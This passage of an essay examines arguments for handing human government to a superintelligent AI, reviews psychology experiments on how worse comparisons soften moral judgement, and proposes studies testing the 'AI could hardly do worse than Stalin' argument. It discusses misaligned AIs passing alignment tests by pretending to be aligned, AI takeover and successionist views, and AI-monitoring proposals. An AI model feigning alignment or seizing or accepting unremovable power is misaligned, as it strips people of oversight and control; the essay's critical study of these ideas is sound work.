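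He was writing about much simpler systems, but his worry applies more strongly to an aligned superintelligence. Suppose an AI could predict exactly what a town would decide about a new reservoir after a year of debate, and it announced the decision on the first day. The town would get the right reservoir, but nobody would have persuaded anyone, the farmers who lost their land would never have had a hearing, and people would have less reason to form an opinion next time. Many people seem to care about this. In the Global Dialogues survey described earlier, about two-thirds said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately.

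Instrumentalists reply that democracy is valuable only for its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson, a prominent defender of this view, argues that a vote is a share of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. He concludes that an arrangement of power is justified only if it protects people's interests and rights better than the alternatives. An instrumentalist can add that self-government gives most individuals very little control. By one estimate, an American voter's chance of deciding a presidential election averages about 1 in 60 million. If an AI gave that voter a longer life, a safer street and much more control over their own time, it would be odd to say that losing the vote had made them less free overall.

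This reply may be right about a ruler that everyone somehow knew to be perfect. But an instrumentalist also has to consider how people would find out that the results had become bad, and what they could then do. Although one vote hardly matters, 60 million can remove a government, and a government that knows this behaves differently. An instrumentalist who took the risk of error seriously would want people to be able to remove an AI too.

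Democracies already hand some decisions to people who can make them better than politicians would. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, because politicians were tempted to cut them before elections. Parliament can change the law to take that control back whenever it likes. A handover to AI on similar terms, with a narrow job and a way to take it back, would be fairly easy to defend as legitimate.

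Consent is harder to obtain for anything permanent. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. A world referendum might produce a majority, but the AI would also rule those who voted against it and people born later. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because doing so gives up all later choices. A generation that voted for a ruler nobody could remove would give up its children's choices as well. An AI willing to hold a new vote every ten years and leave if it lost would answer much of the objection, but people would be relying on its goodwill to count the votes and leave.

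The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the same standard to the companies. He argues that they are racing to build machines that will replace people, that nobody voted for this, and that voters would refuse if asked. In his view, Amodei can't fully answer the question of legitimacy by promising democratic control later, because the decision to build such machines is itself political.

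### A choice between AI rule and death

One person who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that he expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once people achieved superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He added that it was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

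He compares AI rule with extinction, which almost any government would improve on, and doesn't mention wars or famines. On the invented scale used earlier, he might score benevolent AI rule at 40, below the average human government at 50 but far above extinction at 0. His preference for AI rule is sensible if extinction is the only alternative. But he would apparently choose human government if he thought it could last, so it would be a mistake to count him as a supporter of AI rule in general.

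So the strength of his comparison depends on whether people can't stop. If one company stops by itself, its rivals will continue, so its employees may reasonably compare their own AI with a worse one from somebody else. But if a government or treaty stopped every company at once, the alternative to superintelligence would be continued human government. Teslo has said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If so, they are treating building superintelligence as inevitable, although it depends partly on what they and others do.

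Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputes the idea that AI rule is inevitable. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture, he argued that much of the AI industry silently accepts a future in which machines run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept this future because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He pointed out that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment and much less human control than there is.

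That is a fair point against the forecasters' timing, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen when AI can do nearly every job better than people. Ball admits he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. He hopes instead that people will use AI to expand their own abilities, which is close to the partnership that Danaher considered and doubted.

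Mowshowitz complains that opponents of handover have no workable plan. He says every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, because people who kept control would be competing with others who gave more of it to their AIs. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AIs to monitor other AIs, and to keep aligned ones far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Mowshowitz thinks well of Barak's post but notes that the plan needs a cap on the rate of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

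This complaint is a problem for Altman, Wang and Amodei, who say that people should stay in charge while their companies try to build more powerful AI. They should explain to the public how people would control a system that was better than them at everything, including politics. But the complaint isn't an argument for handover, and Mowshowitz doesn't offer it as one. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover and is less doomed than handover is not to build superintelligent AI. The man who spoke to Teslo left out this option, which would be very hard to arrange but should be considered.

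### If people are wrong about the alignment

Alexander's condition requires people to be satisfied that the AI is fully aligned, but they could be mistaken. Suppose half of all godlike AIs would be aligned, and developers have a test that 99 percent of the aligned ones pass. The test's value depends on how many misaligned AIs also pass, perhaps by pretending to be aligned. The table gives the chance that an AI that passed is aligned, and its expected score as a ruler, assuming that a misaligned AI causes extinction, which scores 0. An aligned AI scores either 60, as in the earlier gamble, or 95, which is closer to what Alexander seems to have in mind.

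| Misaligned AIs that pass | Chance that an AI that passed is aligned | Expected score if aligned rule scores 60 | Expected score if aligned rule scores 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 57 | 90 |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 50 | 79 |
| 50 percent | 66 percent | 40 | 63 |
| All of them | 50 percent | 30 | 47 |

The last column helps explain why people who expect a near-utopia will accept a poor test. Even if half of misaligned AIs could pass, the gamble would score 63, against 50 for the average human government. But that comparison assumes people must choose now. If they waited twenty years for a test that only 5 percent of misaligned AIs could pass, they would lose at most 45 points a year for twenty years, or less than one point a year averaged over a thousand years. In return, the chance that their new ruler was misaligned would fall from 34 percent to 5 percent. Waiting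 has dangers too, including nuclear war, but a one-in-three chance of extinction is a large risk to take to avoid them.

If people know that the AI is misaligned, there is no case for handing government to it. Nobody should hire a provider that wants something different from its customers and can't be dismissed. The existence of bad human governments doesn't change this, because the service-provider argument was for choosing whoever would govern best, which takes more than governing better than Stalin.

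Some successionists might welcome an AI takeover anyway. Teslo quotes the writer Ginevra Davis, who describes humans as "an intermediary step" towards the machines that will replace them. But someone with that view values what comes after humanity, and isn't claiming that people would be better governed. Handoverists have as much reason as anyone to fear a misaligned AI, because if it seized power, it would probably never give it up to the aligned AI they hope for.

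## Experiments on why a worse example makes a harm look acceptable

The claim that an AI could hardly do worse than Stalin reassures many people. Bandura would call this advantageous comparison, but he illustrated it only with cases such as the arms dealer's. Other psychologists have tested in experiments whether a worse example changes people's judgement.

### The same misdeed in worse company

In the 1960s Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave people different lists of misdeeds and asked them to judge how wrong each one was. He reported in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968) that people judged the same acts more leniently when the list also contained worse ones.

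In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) asked 81 students to rate 16 of Parducci's misdeeds on a scale from 1 (not particularly bad) to 9 (extremely evil). Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 1.2, stealing hotel towels 2.8, pocketing a tip left for the waitress 5.2, and poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barks 8.1. Based on Parducci's finding, someone who had just read about the dog would judge the towel theft less harshly.

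Parducci had a formula for such shifts, which he also applied to the heaviness of weights and the sweetness of lemonade. As Parducci explains in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, a rating *J* is a compromise between two numbers:

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

*R* is the item's position, from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest items a person has in mind. *F* is its rank, the share of the other items that fall below it. The weight *w* determines how much the position counts compared with the rank, and Parducci often set it at one half.

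He tested the formula with small sums of money. One group turned over cards worth 1 to 21 cents, most of them near the top of that range. A second group turned over cards worth 7 to 27 cents, most of them near the bottom. Both groups won an average of 14 cents a card, but the first group's satisfaction averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale and the second group's averaged 3.4. The formula had predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

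The same formula can show what a choice of baseline might do to a listener. On the invented scale used earlier, the worst regimes score 10, the average government 50 and the best achievable government 75. Suppose an AI government would score 30. With *w* at one half, the formula gives these ratings, where 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest:

| Governments the listener has in mind | *R* | *F* | Rating of the AI |
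|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, the average government and the best achievable one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those three and one of the worst regimes | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Only the AI and one of the worst regimes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is equally good in every row. A speaker who mentions only Stalin puts the listener in the last row, and even a listener who remembers better governments moves from the first row to the second.

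In these experiments, a worse example may change how people use words without changing what they think of the harm. People can call a mouse large and an elephant small while knowing that the elephant is bigger. Likewise, a student who calls towel theft "not particularly bad" after reading about a poisoned dog may have the same opinion of the theft as before. Parducci distinguished how good something seems in its context from whether people would choose it. A listener could rate an AI highly compared with tyrants and still refuse to replace Denmark's government with it.

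Prison sentences are a better measure, since a month is the same length whatever crime a person has just read about. Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, asked 152 students in the Basque Country to sentence five offenders. Half began with four fairly serious crimes, including negligent homicide and the sexual exploitation of minors, and the rest began with four milder ones, such as a road safety offence. All then sentenced the same violent robber to between 12 and 36 months.

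Students who had judged the serious crimes more often chose 12 or 16 months for the robber, while the others more often chose 32 or 36. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just used, can't explain this result. The students who judged serious crimes had just given longer sentences, of up to five years, so anchoring would have made them harsher towards the robber.

The other crimes affected the sentence for the robbery even though they were no evidence about the robbery, just as the Somme is no evidence about how an AI would rule. But in a mock-trial experiment where people judged two cases in a row, each an assault or a murder, the severity of the first crime produced no contrast in how they judged the second. One earlier case may be too few to produce the effect, or the effect may be less reliable than the Basque result suggests.

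The effect probably also depends on judging the two harms separately. In his main experiments, Birnbaum asked 138 students how wrong a pair of misdeeds was as a whole. The worse act had more influence on their judgments, so the pair seemed worse than the average of its parts. Someone judging a whole century that contained both the Second World War and an AI takeover would presumably not judge it less harshly because of the war. But in the popular argument, the listener judges the AI alone, just after thinking about the war.

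### When the offender could have done worse

The claim that AI "could hardly do worse" resembles an excuse embezzlers use. In 2018 a Belgian accountant who had taken €500,000 of public money said in his defence that he could have taken much more, and the judges were lenient. Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2022), in *A Reference Point Bias in Judging Cheaters*, tested whether this excuse works. They told 1,517 people in France about an employee who overcharged his company €200 a week in travel expenses, and asked them to rate his behaviour from 1 (very ethical) to 7 (very unethical).

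| What people read about the €200 | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.96 |
| He could have taken up to €350 without attracting attention | 5.49 |
| He could not have taken more without attracting attention | 5.74 |

Knowing that he could have taken more made people about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The effect was smaller for a manager who dumped a pollutant in a river. The manager's rating fell from 6.84 to 6.60.

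The last row of the table complicates the explanation. If people were rewarding the employee's restraint, they should have judged him clearly more harshly when he took all he could. But after Clot and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, that rating was not reliably different from either of the others. Mentioning any limit may be enough to soften people's judgments somewhat.

People in every group still considered the cheating unethical. A shift of this size would make a listener a little less opposed to an AI takeover, and might matter for someone who was undecided. It is far too small to explain how a person could go from horror to approval.

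People also make flattering comparisons without a speaker prompting them. According to *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, people believed on average that 84 percent of others illegally downloaded more software than they did. If they had judged their own position correctly, the average would have been about 50 percent. How serious they considered their own downloading depended on how they thought it compared with other people's, not on how much they downloaded. A speaker who defends AI rule by comparing it with Stalin's may be doing something similar, and may sincerely believe that Stalin was a typical human ruler.

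### Excuses and aggression among schoolchildren

These experiments measured opinions about other people's conduct. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, studied 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 at four schools near Rome to find out whether excuses are connected with what people do themselves. The pupils said how far they agreed with 32 statements, four for each of Bandura's eight mechanisms. One of the four on advantageous comparison was "It is okay to insult a classmate because beating him/her is worse". In the other three, the excuse for damaging property was that some people beat others up, the excuse for stealing some money was that others steal a lot, and the excuse for shoplifting was that people do worse illegal things.

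The researchers added up each child's answers and compared the totals with reports of how often the child fought, hurt or insulted others. For the 675 older pupils, the correlation was 0.36 when the pupils described their own aggression and 0.29 when classmates or mothers did. For the 124 younger pupils, it was 0.52 with their own reports, 0.46 with classmates' and 0.38 with mothers'. Children who accepted more excuses tended to be more aggressive, though with many exceptions.

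The study says less about comparison in particular, because Bandura and colleagues analysed it together with moral justification and euphemism, the other ways of reinterpreting conduct:

| Type of excuse | Correlation with aggression | Correlation with delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting the conduct, including by comparison | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Blaming or dehumanising the victim | 0.33 | 0.39 |
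| Obscuring responsibility | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Distorting the consequences | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Moral justification may account for most of the first row. The pupils relied on it more than on comparison, perhaps because making a good comparison takes some skill.

The statement about insulting a classmate has the same structure as the argument about AI. Beating a classmate is worse than insulting one, but that doesn't make the insult okay, since the child could do neither. A pupil in a hurry might tick "agree" because half the sentence is true. The argument about AI also begins with a truth, that humans have been monstrously cruel, and a listener who has just agreed with that may judge the rest less carefully.

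People are less likely to notice a gap in an argument when they find its conclusion believable. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people arguments whose conclusions did not follow from the premises. People accepted 71 percent of the arguments with believable conclusions and only 10 percent of those with unbelievable ones. Talk of human cruelty may therefore persuade someone who already likes the idea of an impartial machine ruler more easily than someone who finds the idea absurd.

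In 2014 Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel confirmed the link between excuses and aggression by combining 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18. The average correlation was 0.28. It was higher in studies that measured both in the same way, for instance by asking the same child about both, so some of the link may come from how children fill in questionnaires.

A correlation also doesn't show that the excuse comes before the act. A boy who hits people may decide afterwards that hitting isn't serious so that he can keep thinking well of himself. The sociologist Travis Hirschi made this objection in 1969 to an earlier theory of delinquents' excuses. Bandura and colleagues tested statistical models in which a general tendency to aggression came first and the excuses followed, and these fitted their data much worse than their own model. But they had measured everything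 at about the same time, and they advised some caution about causes.

They also cited experiments in which some of the other mechanisms made people more aggressive, but none that tested advantageous comparison. The evidence that a worse example makes people judge a harm leniently is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them do harm.

### Kulveit's hypothesis about people who build AI

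If excuses often follow acts, the argument about AI may appeal most to people who are already helping to build it. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who described gradual disempowerment, proposed something like this in his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. People who think of themselves as good find it painful to do work that might end in catastrophe. Ideas that present AI replacing humanity as good, heroic or inevitable relieve this discomfort, so he expects them to spread whether or not they are true. He expects a low opinion of humanity to be one of their ingredients.

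Kulveit's hypothesis is about how ideas spread, and any pattern that seems to fit it has other explanations. If AI developers think worse of human government than other people do, they might have held that view before they joined the industry, and even joined because of it. To test whether the work changes people's views, researchers could question new employees before they start and again two years later, along with people who had turned down similar jobs. If the hypothesis is right, the employees' opinion of human rule should fall more than that of the people who turned down the jobs, particularly among employees who think their work is dangerous.

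The hypothesis also can't explain why 41 percent of young voters told Rasmussen Reports that they would give an AI control of most public policy, because hardly any of them build AI. They may have a milder version of the same motive, since it is unpleasant to expect a disaster one cannot prevent. A person who feels helpless about AI might be glad to hear that its rule would be no worse than their current government's.

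### Why extinction does not stand out

The comparison with human history would be less persuasive if people saw extinction as a different kind of disaster from a war. Parfit predicted that most people would not, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to consider no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit had used 99 percent, but the researchers chose 80 so that recovery would seem plausible.

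Nearly everyone ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent or the one between 80 percent and everyone. Only 23 percent of the British sample and 19 percent of the American one chose the second difference, which Schubert and colleagues describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups, which the researchers formed at random, saw altered versions:

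| Version | British, percent | American, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44 | 35 |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead | 47 | 29 |
| Text asks people to consider the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| Survivors' descendants eventually live in a utopia | 77 | 67 |

All the increases were statistically reliable except the one for sterility among Americans. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when there were fewer human deaths to think about, so it seems the deaths usually take up their attention. A short text about the future roughly doubled that share in both countries. Many people had apparently failed to think of the future, rather than considered it and rejected it as unimportant.

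This matters for the argument about AI because people can picture human atrocities more easily than an AI takeover. They have seen photographs of the trenches and can name some of the dead. The victims of an AI takeover are hypothetical, and the people who would never be born because of it are even more abstract. If people attend mainly to suffering they can picture, listeners who hear the Somme described and extinction mentioned only in passing will give too little weight to extinction.

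But the 77 percent of British participants who did not see extinction as uniquely bad were not necessarily mistaken. The first catastrophe kills four times as many people as the step from there to extinction, so someone who cares only about deaths should consider it the greater difference. Those participants also did not say that extinction was about as bad as the Second World War. Extinction would kill some forty times as many people as a century of human misrule, so the human record looks comparable only to someone who neglects the number of deaths or thinks extinction very unlikely.

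In a separate American sample of 183 people, those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. This suggests that the argument could also work by lowering a listener's expectations. Dwelling on human cruelty may make the future under human rule seem less good, and so less bad to lose. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a generally cheerful person might give higher answers to both questions.

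A newer study found that a comparison can also make extinction look worse. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent, but it was 9.5 percent among the half who had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Thinking about a city first let them see how much more was at stake in extinction.

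The order and form of the question therefore matter. A speaker who says "humans killed 200 million people, so how bad could an AI be?" uses the deaths to make the AI seem less threatening. The same deaths can make extinction seem worse if the speaker instead asks, "If 200 million deaths are a horror, what would eight billion be?"

Coleman and colleagues then asked how people would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and current problems such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction, people who had thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thinking about the city had halved the probability that people said would justify giving extinction the highest priority, but it hardly affected the priority they gave it. People who agree that an AI could hardly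 do worse might likewise do nothing to help one.

### The belief that people are getting worse

The argument about AI also depends on listeners having a low opinion of humans, which many people do. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions about whether people's morals had changed, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. They were as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

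If people had become steadily less kind and honest, their descriptions of those around them should have got worse too. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore looked at 107 other questions, which about 4.5 million people answered between 1965 and 2020. One asked whether others had treated the respondent with respect throughout the previous day, and another asked how often the respondent had carried a stranger's belongings. Mastroianni said in Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) that none of the answers had changed meaningfully over time.

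Parducci's work suggests an objection. If people rate their neighbours against what is normal at the time, the ratings could stay the same while everyone slowly becomes ruder. This is less of a problem for questions about specific acts, such as carrying a stranger's bags, and for experiments in which people choose between keeping money and cooperating with others. An analysis of 511 such experiments conducted between 1961 and 2017 found that cooperation had risen by about 10 percentage points. When Mastroianni and Gilbert paid people for accurate guesses about that change, the participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 points, according to PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion*.

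Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to two biases. Bad behaviour attracts more attention than good behaviour, so people hear more about it. Bad memories also tend to lose their force faster than good ones. As a result, people today seem less decent than people in the past.

The illusion of moral decline may make human rule seem somewhat worse than it is. Mastroianni and Gilbert studied everyday kindness and honesty, and deliberately left out atrocities. They also asked whether people think morality has changed, whereas the argument about AI depends on how bad human rulers have been. If anything, fading memories should make past rulers look better. Biased attention is more relevant, because news about countries at war reaches more people than news about countries at peace, which could easily lead someone to believe that most governments are violent.

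The illusion of moral decline also encourages a different argument for AI rule, that people are getting worse and should give up power before they do something terrible. If Mastroianni and Gilbert are right, the premise that people are getting worse is false. Humans still have a terrible record of war and misrule, whatever people believe about moral decline.

More specific questions may correct some of the pessimism. Although most Americans said that morality in general had declined, 59 percent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 51 percent said the same about the treatment of people with physical disabilities. A listener who hears that humans are hopeless at governing could ask which humans have governed badly and what they did badly.

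### How to test the comparison with AI

None of these experiments asked people to compare rule by an AI with rule by humans, or measured whether accepting the comparison makes anyone help an AI. Researchers could test the first question fairly cheaply. They would describe the same misaligned AI to everyone, explaining that it has taken control of all governments, pursues a goal its developers never intended and cannot be removed. Before that description, four groups would read different things:

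| Group | What it reads first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | An account of Stalin's terror and the Somme |
| 3 | An account of some well-governed countries |
| 4 | An account of deadly earthquakes and plagues |

All participants would then say how acceptable the AI's rule would be, and how many people they expect to be alive and well after fifty years of it. If reading about atrocities made the AI's rule seem more acceptable without changing what participants expected it to do, that would be a contrast effect. If they also expected better treatment from the AI, they would be mistaking facts about humans for evidence about the AI. Responses to the text about earthquakes and plagues would show whether any gloomy text has the same effect.

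If the effect were as large as the one Clot and colleagues found for expenses, about 160 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An effect half as large would require more than 600 per group. Coleman and colleagues found that people's stated judgements can change while their priorities stay the same, so the researchers should also give participants a small bonus and let them donate some of it to an organisation that works to prevent AI takeovers.

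Refusing to donate is very different from helping an AI gain power, and a group game could come closer. Five players would earn money together by solving puzzles, and one of them would act as manager and divide the money. Before the last ten rounds, the group would vote on whether to replace the manager with a program for the rest of the game. The researchers would tell the players that the program aimed to get as many puzzles solved as possible and would pay them only if paying them made them work harder. Half the groups would first read about managers in earlier games who had kept nearly all the money, and the other half would read about managers who had shared it fairly.

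Those earlier managers would not be in the game, and the players could always elect a new manager from among themselves. If the stories about greedy managers still increased votes for the program, the comparison would have led people to give power to a system whose goals they knew differed from their own. To check that the players had not concluded that their own manager would turn greedy, the researchers could also ask how much they expected to earn under the program and under an elected manager.
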